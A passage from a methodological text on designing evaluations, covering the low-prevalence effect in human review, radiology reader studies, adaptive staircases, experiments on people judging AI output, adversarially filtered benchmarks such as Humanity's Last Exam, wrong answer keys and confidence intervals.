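People also break the assumption in other ways. Someone who sees thirty forged signatures in an hour may learn what forgeries look like and do better on the last ten than on the first ten. Hard cases take more effort, so a test full of them tires people sooner. A reviewer who notices that most cases contain a trap will start looking for traps, which raises both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. An adaptive sampler can make this worse if it gives a person more hard items towards the end of a session, because fatigue will then make those items seem harder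 than they are.

### Rare targets in visual search

The best-studied of these effects is the reviewer's shift in criterion. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

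*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where targets appeared in 40% to 60% of displays and one where they appeared in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly changed, with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations and an interval that included zero. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport security officers, did not differ reliably from novices.

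The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. But the direction is clear, and the shift grew as the gap in prevalence between the two conditions widened.

The shift was also 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the shift was still roughly 0.8 or more, since the overall average must lie between the averages of the two groups of studies.

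Some misses happen because people press the wrong key by accident. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff gave 20 people 1,400 displays each and no feedback. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
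| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns come from the people who could correct themselves. They often realised a moment too late that they had seen a target, so Fleck and Mitroff argue that rarity makes people respond too fast rather than see less. Prevalence had no significant effect after corrections, but with ten people in that group, a rise from 4% to 10% could still be real. Participants knew how common targets were before each set of displays, and the researchers had warned them against answering "absent" automatically. Neither prevented the misses in the group without corrections.

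### The mix of targets matters too

A test can have a realistic share of flawed cases and still mislead if it contains the wrong kinds of flaw. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and for any object from a given category. They missed 23% of the category targets when the two kinds of target were equally common, but 37.5% when only one target in five was a category target. When four targets in five were category targets, people no longer missed them more often than specific ones.

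If reviewers miss a kind of flaw partly because it is rare, a tester who samples by difficulty makes it easier to find by showing it more often. The tester then underestimates how often reviewers miss it in normal work. Importance weights can't correct the estimate, because they can't account for misses that didn't happen in the test.

Much larger numbers come from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. When one of the 30 rarest items was present, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, players spotted it only 27% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may exist because the rare ones were harder to see. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item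 effect*, point out that some targets in medicine are similarly rare. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

### Judgements that widen instead

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same thing happened when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told participants to be consistent and paid them for it.

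The effect also appears in ethical judgements. In another of the seven studies, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, the participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. People who grade essays or check a chatbot's answers for harmful advice also make judgements whose boundaries are partly a matter of opinion.

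Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback largely explains the conflicting results. They analysed judgments from 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the other 400 were. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases.

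The researchers think that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious, while people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more readily.

In tasks closer to real searches, withholding feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues describe this result in searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells. A tester therefore can't assume that a test with many flaws to catch always overstates the catch rate, and in a judgement task without feedback, such a test may understate it.

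People can also carry their criterion over from one test to the next. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with the no-feedback version widened their definition of the target as it became rare. Those who had just finished the version with feedback did not, and kept the cautious criterion they had learned there.

### Reader studies in radiology

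In a *reader study*, several radiologists interpret the same images, and the researchers already know which patients had the disease. Such a study would have to be very large if disease were as rare in it as in ordinary screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, so a study with 50 cancers would need images from about 14,000 women, all read by every radiologist. Researchers therefore use *enriched* sets with a much higher share of disease, and they may choose subtle cancers to make differences between readers visible.

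The evidence on whether enrichment changes how radiologists read is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. They consider this plausible because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, which makes hasty key presses less likely. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, link missed cancers in breast screening to the rarity of cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also says the prevalence effect can influence trained radiologists.

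These results conflict less than they seem to if the studies measured different things. Many reader studies collect confidence ratings and report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. If a radiologist becomes more cautious about every image by the same amount, the order of the ratings stays the same, and so does the AUC. Our reviewer has an AUC of about 96% both in the test and in daily work, but catches 90% of the flaws in the test and 70% in daily work.

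An enriched reader study is much more reliable for comparing two kinds of scan, or reading with and without software, than for predicting how many cancers a clinic will miss. Even the comparison can fail if the software changes readers' expectations. A program that marks suspicious areas may help most when readers expect to find nothing, and an enriched study doesn't reproduce that expectation.

### Staircases and QUEST

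Researchers who study perception can often adjust difficulty directly, for instance by making a shape fainter. They then use adaptive methods to find the *threshold*, the signal strength at which a person succeeds at a chosen rate.

A *staircase* makes the next trial harder after a success and easier after a failure. If the steps in both directions are the same size, it settles at the difficulty where success and failure are equally likely, a success rate of 50%. A common variant makes the task harder only after two successes in a row and easier after any failure. It settles where the chance of two successes in a row is 50%, so the success rate on each trial is √0.5, or about 70.7%. Requiring three successes in a row raises the rate to 79.4%.

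*QUEST* is a Bayesian alternative to the staircase. The researcher assumes the shape and slope of the curve relating signal strength to the chance of success, and estimates only its position, which gives the threshold. After every answer, the method updates the probability of each possible threshold and sets the next signal at the most probable one, much as an adaptive test of ability picks its next item. QUEST usually needs fewer trials than a staircase, but assuming the wrong slope makes it less efficient and its uncertainty estimates less reliable.

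As in an adaptive test of ability, the share of right answers does not predict accuracy in normal work. To estimate that accuracy from a threshold, the researcher needs both the whole curve relating accuracy to signal strength and the strength of the signals that occur in practice.

The threshold can also depend on the criterion. Suppose our reviewer answers "flawed" or "sound", and d′ grows in proportion to the size of the flaw. A catch rate of 70.7% requires a d′ of 1.83 with the criterion from the test, and 2.58 with the more cautious criterion from daily work. The threshold is then about 40% higher in daily work, although the reviewer's eyesight and knowledge haven't changed. *Forced choice* largely avoids this problem. The reviewer sees two reports, one of them flawed, and has to pick the flawed one, so general caution doesn't affect the answer.

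Observers can sometimes guess the next trial in a staircase, because it depends on their last answer. Running two staircases at once and choosing between them at random for each trial makes the sequence harder to predict.

### People who judge AI output

Experiments on how well people can supervise AI systems often use questions that participants find hard. If the questions were easy, participants would know the answers, and the experiment would show little about how they deal with an unreliable assistant.

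*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early example. Participants answered either 100 specialised exam questions from MMLU or 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each. They could talk to a language model that often made mistakes. People with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

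Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did too well alone (84% on MMLU, compared with 57% for the other four). The exclusion fits their aim of studying people who lack the knowledge a task requires, but it means the results describe a particular combination of people and questions. A different group might find the same questions easy.

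Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and were less optimistic. On the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't prove that long conversations do harm. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

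In their own first study, 192 people judged answers that a 2023 version of GPT-4 gave to hard two-option questions. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, which gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

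The 75% matters for interpreting such results. In some earlier experiments, the model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a person accepts 90% of a model's right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Person's accuracy | Accuracy of always accepting |
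|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 95% |

The same person looks very useful in the first row and harmful in the last. If a tester reports the two rates separately, readers can work out the other rows, but only if the rates are the same in every row. They may not be, because someone who knows that a model is right 95% of the time will probably check it less carefully than someone who expects half its answers to be wrong.

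### Planted errors

Testers can also insert errors into real AI output, so that they know where the errors are and can choose how serious to make them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers told them that the system could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberate errors of at least two points.

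The researchers planted 34 errors among the 120 scores and later discarded 8 as invalid. The experts disagreed with the remaining 26 in 44% of cases. They also disagreed with 10% of the 80 scores that were within a point of the reference. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too high but only 40% of those that were too low. Bigger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Caught |
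|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A staircase with a target of 50% would move back and forth between errors of 3 and 4 points here. The largest possible error on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points, so the experts missed even the most extreme errors almost half the time.

The experts didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own score in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct score. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have concluded that the experts hardly noticed the errors. Looking only at the agreement ratings would have led the tester to overestimate how much protection the experts provide.

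The 44% may not apply to normal use of the system. The researchers altered 28% of all the scores, but of the 86 they left alone, only 6 (7%) were more than a point from the reference. In the analysed test scores, about 59% of the experts' objections concerned a planted error. If only 7% of scores were wrong and the experts' two rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of objections would concern a real error, and people who are usually wrong when they object may stop objecting.

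The planted errors were also easier in one respect, because the researchers excluded any that experts could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. Recognising some real mistakes requires such knowledge. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although the AI system flagged it.

### Designing the test

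The most direct remedy is to test some people at realistic prevalence. The tester randomly assigns reviewers to an enriched arm, where many reports are flawed, or a realistic arm, where the usual share are. Suppose each arm has 20 reviewers. In the enriched arm, each reviewer reads 50 reports, half of them flawed, which gives 500 chances in total to catch a flaw. In the realistic arm, each reads 500 reports, 1% of them flawed, which gives only 100 chances for ten times as much reading. The standard error of a 70% catch rate is then about 4.6 points, or more if reviewers differ in skill. That is still precise enough to detect a drop from 90% to 70%.

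The realistic arm can be smaller if the tester uses it to measure false alarms rather than catches. False alarms are much easier to measure because sound reports are plentiful. The tester estimates d′ from the enriched arm and k from the false alarm rate in the realistic arm, then uses both to predict the catch rate. For our reviewer, a d′ of 2.56 and a false alarm rate of 2% predict a catch rate of about 70%.

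Fleck and Mitroff's results allow a rough check of this shortcut. In the group that couldn't correct its answers, people missed 10% of targets and had a false alarm rate of 0.70% when half the displays contained a target, which gives a d′ of 3.74. Their false alarm rate fell to 0.06% at the lowest prevalence, from which the formula correctly predicts that they would miss 31% of targets. It also correctly predicts 19% misses at 10% prevalence. This close agreement is partly luck, because each false alarm rate is based on fewer than ten false alarms. In the group that could correct its answers, the formula predicts 23% misses at the lowest prevalence, but people missed only 10%. The shortcut can help plan a test or check its result, but it doesn't replace a realistic arm.

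When testing at 1% prevalence is impractical, 5% or 10% is better than 50%, but it won't show the full effect. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions was associated with a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations. At that rate, a test at 10% would understate the shift at 1% by about half a standard deviation.

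**Hidden cases.** The tester can also mix known hard cases into people's ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 reports a day and 1% are flawed. Adding two flawed reports a day raises the share to about 2%, which the reviewer is unlikely to notice. This gives the tester 100 test cases in 50 working days. The tester can draw these cases by difficulty and use importance weights as usual, because the low share of flaws keeps the reviewer's criterion for flagging a report close to normal.

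Real flaws from past work make better hidden cases than invented ones, because reviewers may learn to recognise an artificial flaw by its style. The tester should avoid adding many examples of one rare kind of flaw, since that would make it easier to find. Someone has to remove the planted reports before anyone acts on them. At the end, the tester can ask the reviewers whether they suspected anything and compare the results of those who did with those of the rest.

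Showing items in a random order, different for each person, prevents practice and fatigue from affecting the same items every time. Both effects remain, so sessions should be about as long as in normal work. If the same people take a realistic test and an enriched one, the realistic test should generally come first. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The only one that worked was to insert short periods with many targets and feedback. Afterward, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. An enriched test with feedback could have the same effect on any test that follows it.

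**Feedback.** In most tests of people, it is best to withhold feedback until the end, because feedback teaches them how common flaws are and what the tester counts as a flaw. But if people get immediate feedback in their normal work, the realistic arm should provide it too. Without feedback, people's definition of a flaw can drift during a judgement task. To check for this, the tester can show the same few borderline cases early and late in the session. If people call them flawed more often the second time, their definition has probably widened.

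A correction factor from another study is a poor substitute for these precautions. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the size of the effect depends on how motivated people are. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations from experience affect a search differently from expectations from instructions. Telling reviewers in an enriched test to behave as if flaws were rare is therefore unlikely to make them work as they do when flaws really are rare.

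## Benchmarks made of items that someone failed

Many benchmark designers build a hard test by running a chosen model or group of people on a large collection of items, discarding the items answered correctly, and scoring every later evaluator on the rest without weights. This method requires no difficulty predictions or sampling probabilities, and even good models get low scores. But the discarded items have no chance of selection, so no weighting can recover accuracy on the original collection from the score.

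### Ways of collecting failures

In *adversarial filtering*, a program removes the items that are easy for a model. HellaSwag, the benchmark about everyday situations, used a form of this method in which language models also wrote the wrong options. A later algorithm, AFLite, works on any classification task. It uses a model to turn each item into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats these steps until a round removes few items.

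Designers can also ask people to write new items against a live model. The writer learns at once whether the model got the item right, and has an incentive to make it fail. Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can judge how two sentences relate logically, was collected in three rounds this way. The second and third rounds used a stronger model than the first. Dynabench is a platform for continuing the process with newer models.

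The best-known recent example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, with $500,000 in prizes. Each question first went to several leading models, and it continued to expert review only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check.

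Some designers use a milder rule. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. Ling and colleagues describe a related practice, historical filtering, in which designers use earlier models' results to keep difficult or discriminating items.

### A second attempt at the same items

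Suppose a tester runs the evaluator once on the pool of 1,000 and keeps the items it fails, on average 40 easy ones and 100 hard ones. It scores 0% on these 140 items by construction. If the evaluator makes an independent second attempt, it passes 40 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.5 = 88 of them and scores 62.9%, although it has not improved.

This is *regression to the mean*. Many of the items are in the set partly because the evaluator was unlucky the first time, and bad luck usually doesn't repeat. (The score matches the earlier uncorrected accuracy because keeping the failures from one attempt includes each item with probability p, its difficulty.)

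The evaluator also fails about 88 of the 860 discarded items on the second attempt, after passing all 860 on the first. A developer who retrains a model and tests it only on its old failures could therefore count 88 repairs and miss 88 new mistakes, even if the training had no effect.

The size of the effect depends on how much the answers vary between attempts. A model that always gives the same answer to a question would score 0% again. On the finished Humanity's Last Exam, models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the text-only questions). Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Noise can explain why a model used in the screening doesn't score zero, but a model that wasn't used may know some of the answers.

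*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measures regression to the mean in SkillsBench, which tests whether added instructions, or "skills", help AI agents. The researchers selected the cases where a skill seemed to do harm, with an average loss of 56.2 percentage points. In trials not used in the selection, the average loss was 9.9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Most of the apparent harm was chance, but some was probably real. Selecting successes had a similar effect. Where agents had done well without a skill, adding one seemed to cause a loss of 16.1 points, but in the separate trials the loss was 0.5 points.

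The remedy is to select items with one set of attempts and measure the starting score with another. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement in models, selected problems that a model had solved in 25% to 75% of eight attempts, then ran each problem another 128 times before testing for any change. The average solve rate rose from 52.2% to 55.2%. The shift was small because the selection used eight attempts and excluded both very easy and very hard problems. All later comparisons used the new measurement as the baseline, so this shift could not be mistaken for improvement.

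The developer in our example should likewise rerun the old model on the 140 items. If the new model scores 70%, its gain on these items is about 7 points, not 70. The developer still needs some of the discarded items to find new mistakes.

### Unfairness to the filtering model

The equally accurate evaluator from the first section, which fails each item with probability 14%, scores 86% on the 140 items, while the evaluator that did the filtering scores 62.9%. Even an evaluator that fails 30% of items at random would score 70% and appear better than the filtering evaluator, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes on the whole pool.

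The same applies to comparisons between people and models. If a designer keeps only the questions a model failed, people who are no more accurate than the model overall can score much higher than it on the resulting test. Questions that people failed, like those in some of the oversight experiments described earlier, can also favour models.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite with each of 18 language models on four datasets, two about the logical relation between sentences and two about common sense. They then trained the same 18 models separately and scored them on every filtered set.

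Stronger filtering models generally produced sets that were harder for all models. On one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking on the set it had filtered, and it never rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places.

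Adversarial NLI showed a similar pattern. In its last two rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model that the question writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below chance. Such a score is typical of this kind of selection, because the test contains questions that the targeted model gets wrong.

These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Two tests from 2026 used much larger models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied a related kind of filtering on an exam for Ukrainian judges, meant to remove questions that a model could answer from the four options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each of 11,990 questions, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov discarded the questions it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored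 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%, so the filter had left many clues that a stronger model could use.

Huang and colleagues found much less unfairness with their milder rule. They repeated the selection, leaving out each model in turn and using the other six to choose the questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the sizes of the selected sets.

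| Model | Score on all 2,665 questions | Score on questions chosen by the other six models | Score on the published set | Questions that only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron Super | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
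| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

Taking part in the selection lowered a model's score by 0.8 to 6.0 points. Llama lost the most because its failures added 191 questions that every other model had answered correctly.

The published set necessarily ranks these six models in the same order as the full set. The selection rule removed 969 questions that all seven models had answered correctly, so every model lost the same number of right answers. When a model's own answers were not used to select its questions, only Nemotron and Gemma 3 swapped places, with scores 0.2 points apart.

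Qwen3.8-27B is a better test because it comes from outside the group. It scored 72.0% on all the questions, 1.9 points below Gemma 4, but the two tied at 59.0% on the published set. Huang and colleagues see the tie as evidence that the filtering preserved the ranking, but it also shows that the filtering slightly favored Qwen. The 969 removed questions included about 50 that Qwen had failed and, by definition, none that Gemma 4 had failed.

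The strict rule used for Humanity's Last Exam is harsher on the models that do the screening. If all of them must fail a question for it to be included, the selection removes all their right answers and any information about which model was better. Any ranking of those models on the finished test therefore depends on how their later answers differ from their first ones.

### Wrong answer keys among the failures

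An item with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because evaluators fail it by answering correctly. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 items in the pool have wrong keys and the evaluator fails all 20. It also fails about 137 of the other 980, so 20 of the 157 kept items, or about 13%, have wrong keys.

Requiring repeated failures removes easy items that the evaluator failed by bad luck, but it keeps all the wrong keys:

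| Failures required | Items kept | Share with a wrong key | Same evaluator's score on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 13% | 55% |
| 2 | 71 | 28% | 37% |
| 3 | 45 | 45% | 28% |

If every key were correct, the last column would be 63%, 52% and 50%. Much of the fall to 28% therefore comes from wrong keys, but a designer who saw the score might conclude that the test had become very demanding. A more capable filtering model also raises the share of wrong keys among the items it fails. If it fails only 2% of the correctly keyed items, about half of its failures have a wrong key.

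The film reviews from the active testing experiments are a real example, since most of the 45 sentences with the highest loss had the wrong label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* also checked a wider group of 136 sentences, for which the model had given the recorded label a probability below 5%, and found that 67% had the wrong label. These mislabelled sentences, about 91 in all, are less than 1% of the pool of 10,000, but they would make up most of a benchmark built only from the 136 failures.

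Phang and colleagues saw a related pattern in both sentence datasets, where five people had labelled each item. The stronger the filtering model, the less those people had agreed about the items that remained. The researchers could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Correcting the answer key doesn't help with an ambiguous item, because more than one answer is defensible.

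Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to wrong answer keys because it sent reviewers only the questions that models had failed. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had contained a wrong key and the models had failed all of them, these would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. The reviewers then had to find the mistakes in specialised questions that few people can answer.

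*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with experts and language models. The researchers accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect the score. The next table shows how scores changed on the text-only questions, and separately on those whose problem or answer they corrected.

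| Model | All questions, before and after | Corrected questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 36.4% | 7.9%, 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9%, 29.0% | 8.3%, 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the corrected ones. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected the score. That is far more than the 2% in our example, and the uncertain questions may contain more errors.

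The corrected scores might be somewhat too high because answers from leading models were part of the evidence for finding and fixing faults. Experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key if the models disagreed with it than if the models made the same mistake.

Faulty items also affect benchmarks that weren't built from failures. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real software bugs and its solution must pass automatic checks, but a faulty check can reject a correct solution. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated public scores on this and four other benchmarks without the tasks flagged by an automated audit. Removing only the tasks with major faults changed the scores enough to matter when ranking models. The paper recommends publishing an audit-adjusted score alongside the original.

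An audit that looks only at failures is itself biased, because it finds the wrong keys that lowered the evaluator's score but misses those that raised it by matching its wrong answers. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of passes too, and correct wrong keys where possible instead of deleting hard items. About 45 of the 136 high-loss film-review sentences, for example, had correct labels, so the mistakes were the model's and a score calculated without those sentences would be too high.

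### Why these benchmarks are still useful

When leading models score over 90% on an ordinary benchmark, most of the items no longer help separate them. Suppose two evaluators both pass 95% of the easy items in our pool, but one passes 50% of the hard items and the other 60%. On the whole pool, they are only 2 points apart. If both take the same 100 random items and their mistakes are otherwise independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the result is mostly chance. On 100 hard items, they are 10 points apart with a standard error of 7. It would take about 900 random items to separate them equally well.

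This gain is fair only if the items are hard for both evaluators, not just the one used to filter them. Humanity's Last Exam seems to have met this condition reasonably well for later models. A year after its release, the scores of the models Zhai and colleagues tested still spanned about 20 points, and correcting the faulty questions did not change the ranking of the five models in the table. The wrong answer keys had made all the models look worse than they were.

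Huang and colleagues distinguish between how long a benchmark can separate models and how long its original range of scores remains typical. Their seven models, chosen in August 2026, scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the filtered questions. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. All seven original models were open-weight, so some closed models might have scored above the range from the beginning. The questions still separated the models well in October, but an August statement that leading models answer about half of them correctly would have been badly out of date. Huang and colleagues recommend publishing the selection date, the models used for filtering, and the difficulty of each item.

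With that information, a reader can use the score to compare models that took no part in the selection, or to follow progress on the same questions. The score doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary work, or on expert questions in general. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. They also present them as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts, but readers can't infer the size of that gap from the score, because the screening removed questions that the models could answer. Measuring the gap would require experts and models to answer the same questions, chosen without regard to whether either group had failed them.

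If the designer has kept the discarded items, a tester can still estimate accuracy on the original collection. In our pool, with correct keys, the tester could rerun the evaluator on all 140 old failures and on 100 random items from the other 860. The expected scores are 62.9% on the old failures and 89.8% on the random items. Weighting them by the sizes of the two groups gives 0.14 × 62.9% + 0.86 × 89.8% = 86%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 100 extra items thus give the tester an estimate of ordinary accuracy in addition to the hard test.

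## Stopping, comparing evaluators and reporting the result

We calculated most of the standard errors so far from difficulties we assumed we knew. A tester who runs a single test must estimate the standard error from its results, and usually reports it as a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate. An interval's *coverage* is how often it contains the true value over many repeated tests. A 95% interval should miss the true value in one test out of twenty.

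### Putting an interval on the estimate

The standard error of the plain weighted mean is the standard deviation of the weighted losses divided by √M, provided items are drawn with replacement and fixed probabilities. In the earlier run of 35 easy and 65 hard draws, the weighted losses are 2.8 for each of the two easy failures, 0.28 for each of the 32 hard failures and 0 for the rest. Their standard deviation is 0.40, so the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. The 95% interval for the error rate is 14.6% ± 7.9 percentage points.

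When the tester draws in proportion to difficulty, this 95% interval contains the true error rate in only about 80% of tests. About 24% of tests of this length contain no easy failure. Every weighted loss in such a test is 0 or 0.28, so the results look much more consistent than they should. A typical one has 36 hard failures, an estimated error rate of 10.1% and an interval from 7.4% to 12.7%, which excludes the true 14%. The √p rule raises the coverage to about 93%, because easy failures come up more often and weigh less.

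A tester can find this out beforehand by simulating the test many times, treating the predicted difficulties as true, and counting how often the interval contains the known answer. Repeating the simulation with a few confident errors added is also worthwhile.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* uses a *bootstrap* to estimate LURE's error from a single run. The tester draws M losses at random, with replacement, from the run's M weighted losses and averages them. After 1,000 repetitions, the variance of the averages estimates the variance of the LURE score. Because LURE is unbiased, its variance equals its mean squared error.

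The researchers compared these estimates with the error observed over 100 repeated runs. Their approximate 95% intervals contained that error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time for most runs with at least 100 labels. The intervals are for the mean squared error, so these figures don't show how often an interval around the model's accuracy or average loss would contain the true value.

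The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here because each draw changes what remains in the pool, and the resampling doesn't account for this. For a simple average, it gives the same answer as the standard-deviation formula, apart from simulation noise, so it also underestimates the error when the sample contains no easy failures. It can overestimate the error when the test uses a large share of the pool. If a tester draws 500 of 1,000 items at random without replacement, the bootstrap standard error is about 41% too large. If the test covers the whole pool, the score is exact, but the bootstrap standard error is still usually above zero.

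Wu and colleagues give an interval for their prediction-adjusted estimate:

accuracy ± 1.96 × σ/√M, with σ² = average of [(z − s)/(Nq)]² − (W − S)².

Here z is a drawn item's result, s is its predicted chance of a pass, W is the plain weighted accuracy and S is the predicted accuracy of the pool. If the predictions change during the test, the last term is an average over the draws. For our run, with predictions of 95% and 50%, the interval is 85.4% ± 7.2 points. This is slightly too narrow because W is the impossible 101.6% from earlier. Replacing W with the estimate of 85.4% widens the interval to ± 7.9 points.

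Such errors have less effect in longer tests. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, average coverage was close to 95%. It fell short by less than one percentage point in the smallest tests, which had about 240 to 300 questions. They think this is probably because the bell curve behind the 1.96 is less accurate for short tests. Coverage showed no trend with a model's release date or accuracy, although with 100 repetitions per model, each model's coverage is uncertain by about 2 percentage points.

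This interval requires drawing questions with replacement. Each draw's result must average to the true accuracy, whatever happened earlier, and the spread of the results must stabilize as the test goes on. Drawing with replacement helps meet these conditions because the full pool stays the same, mixing in uniform sampling limits the weights, and the sampling probabilities stabilize as the predictions do. Removing used questions, the shortcut described earlier, undermines both conditions.

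### Stopping when the interval looks good

An ordinary interval is valid when the tester fixes the length of the test in advance. If the tester checks the interval during the test and stops when it looks good, each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. Ordinary 95% intervals miss the true value at least once in about 14% of tests with five equally spaced checks, and in about 25% of tests with twenty.

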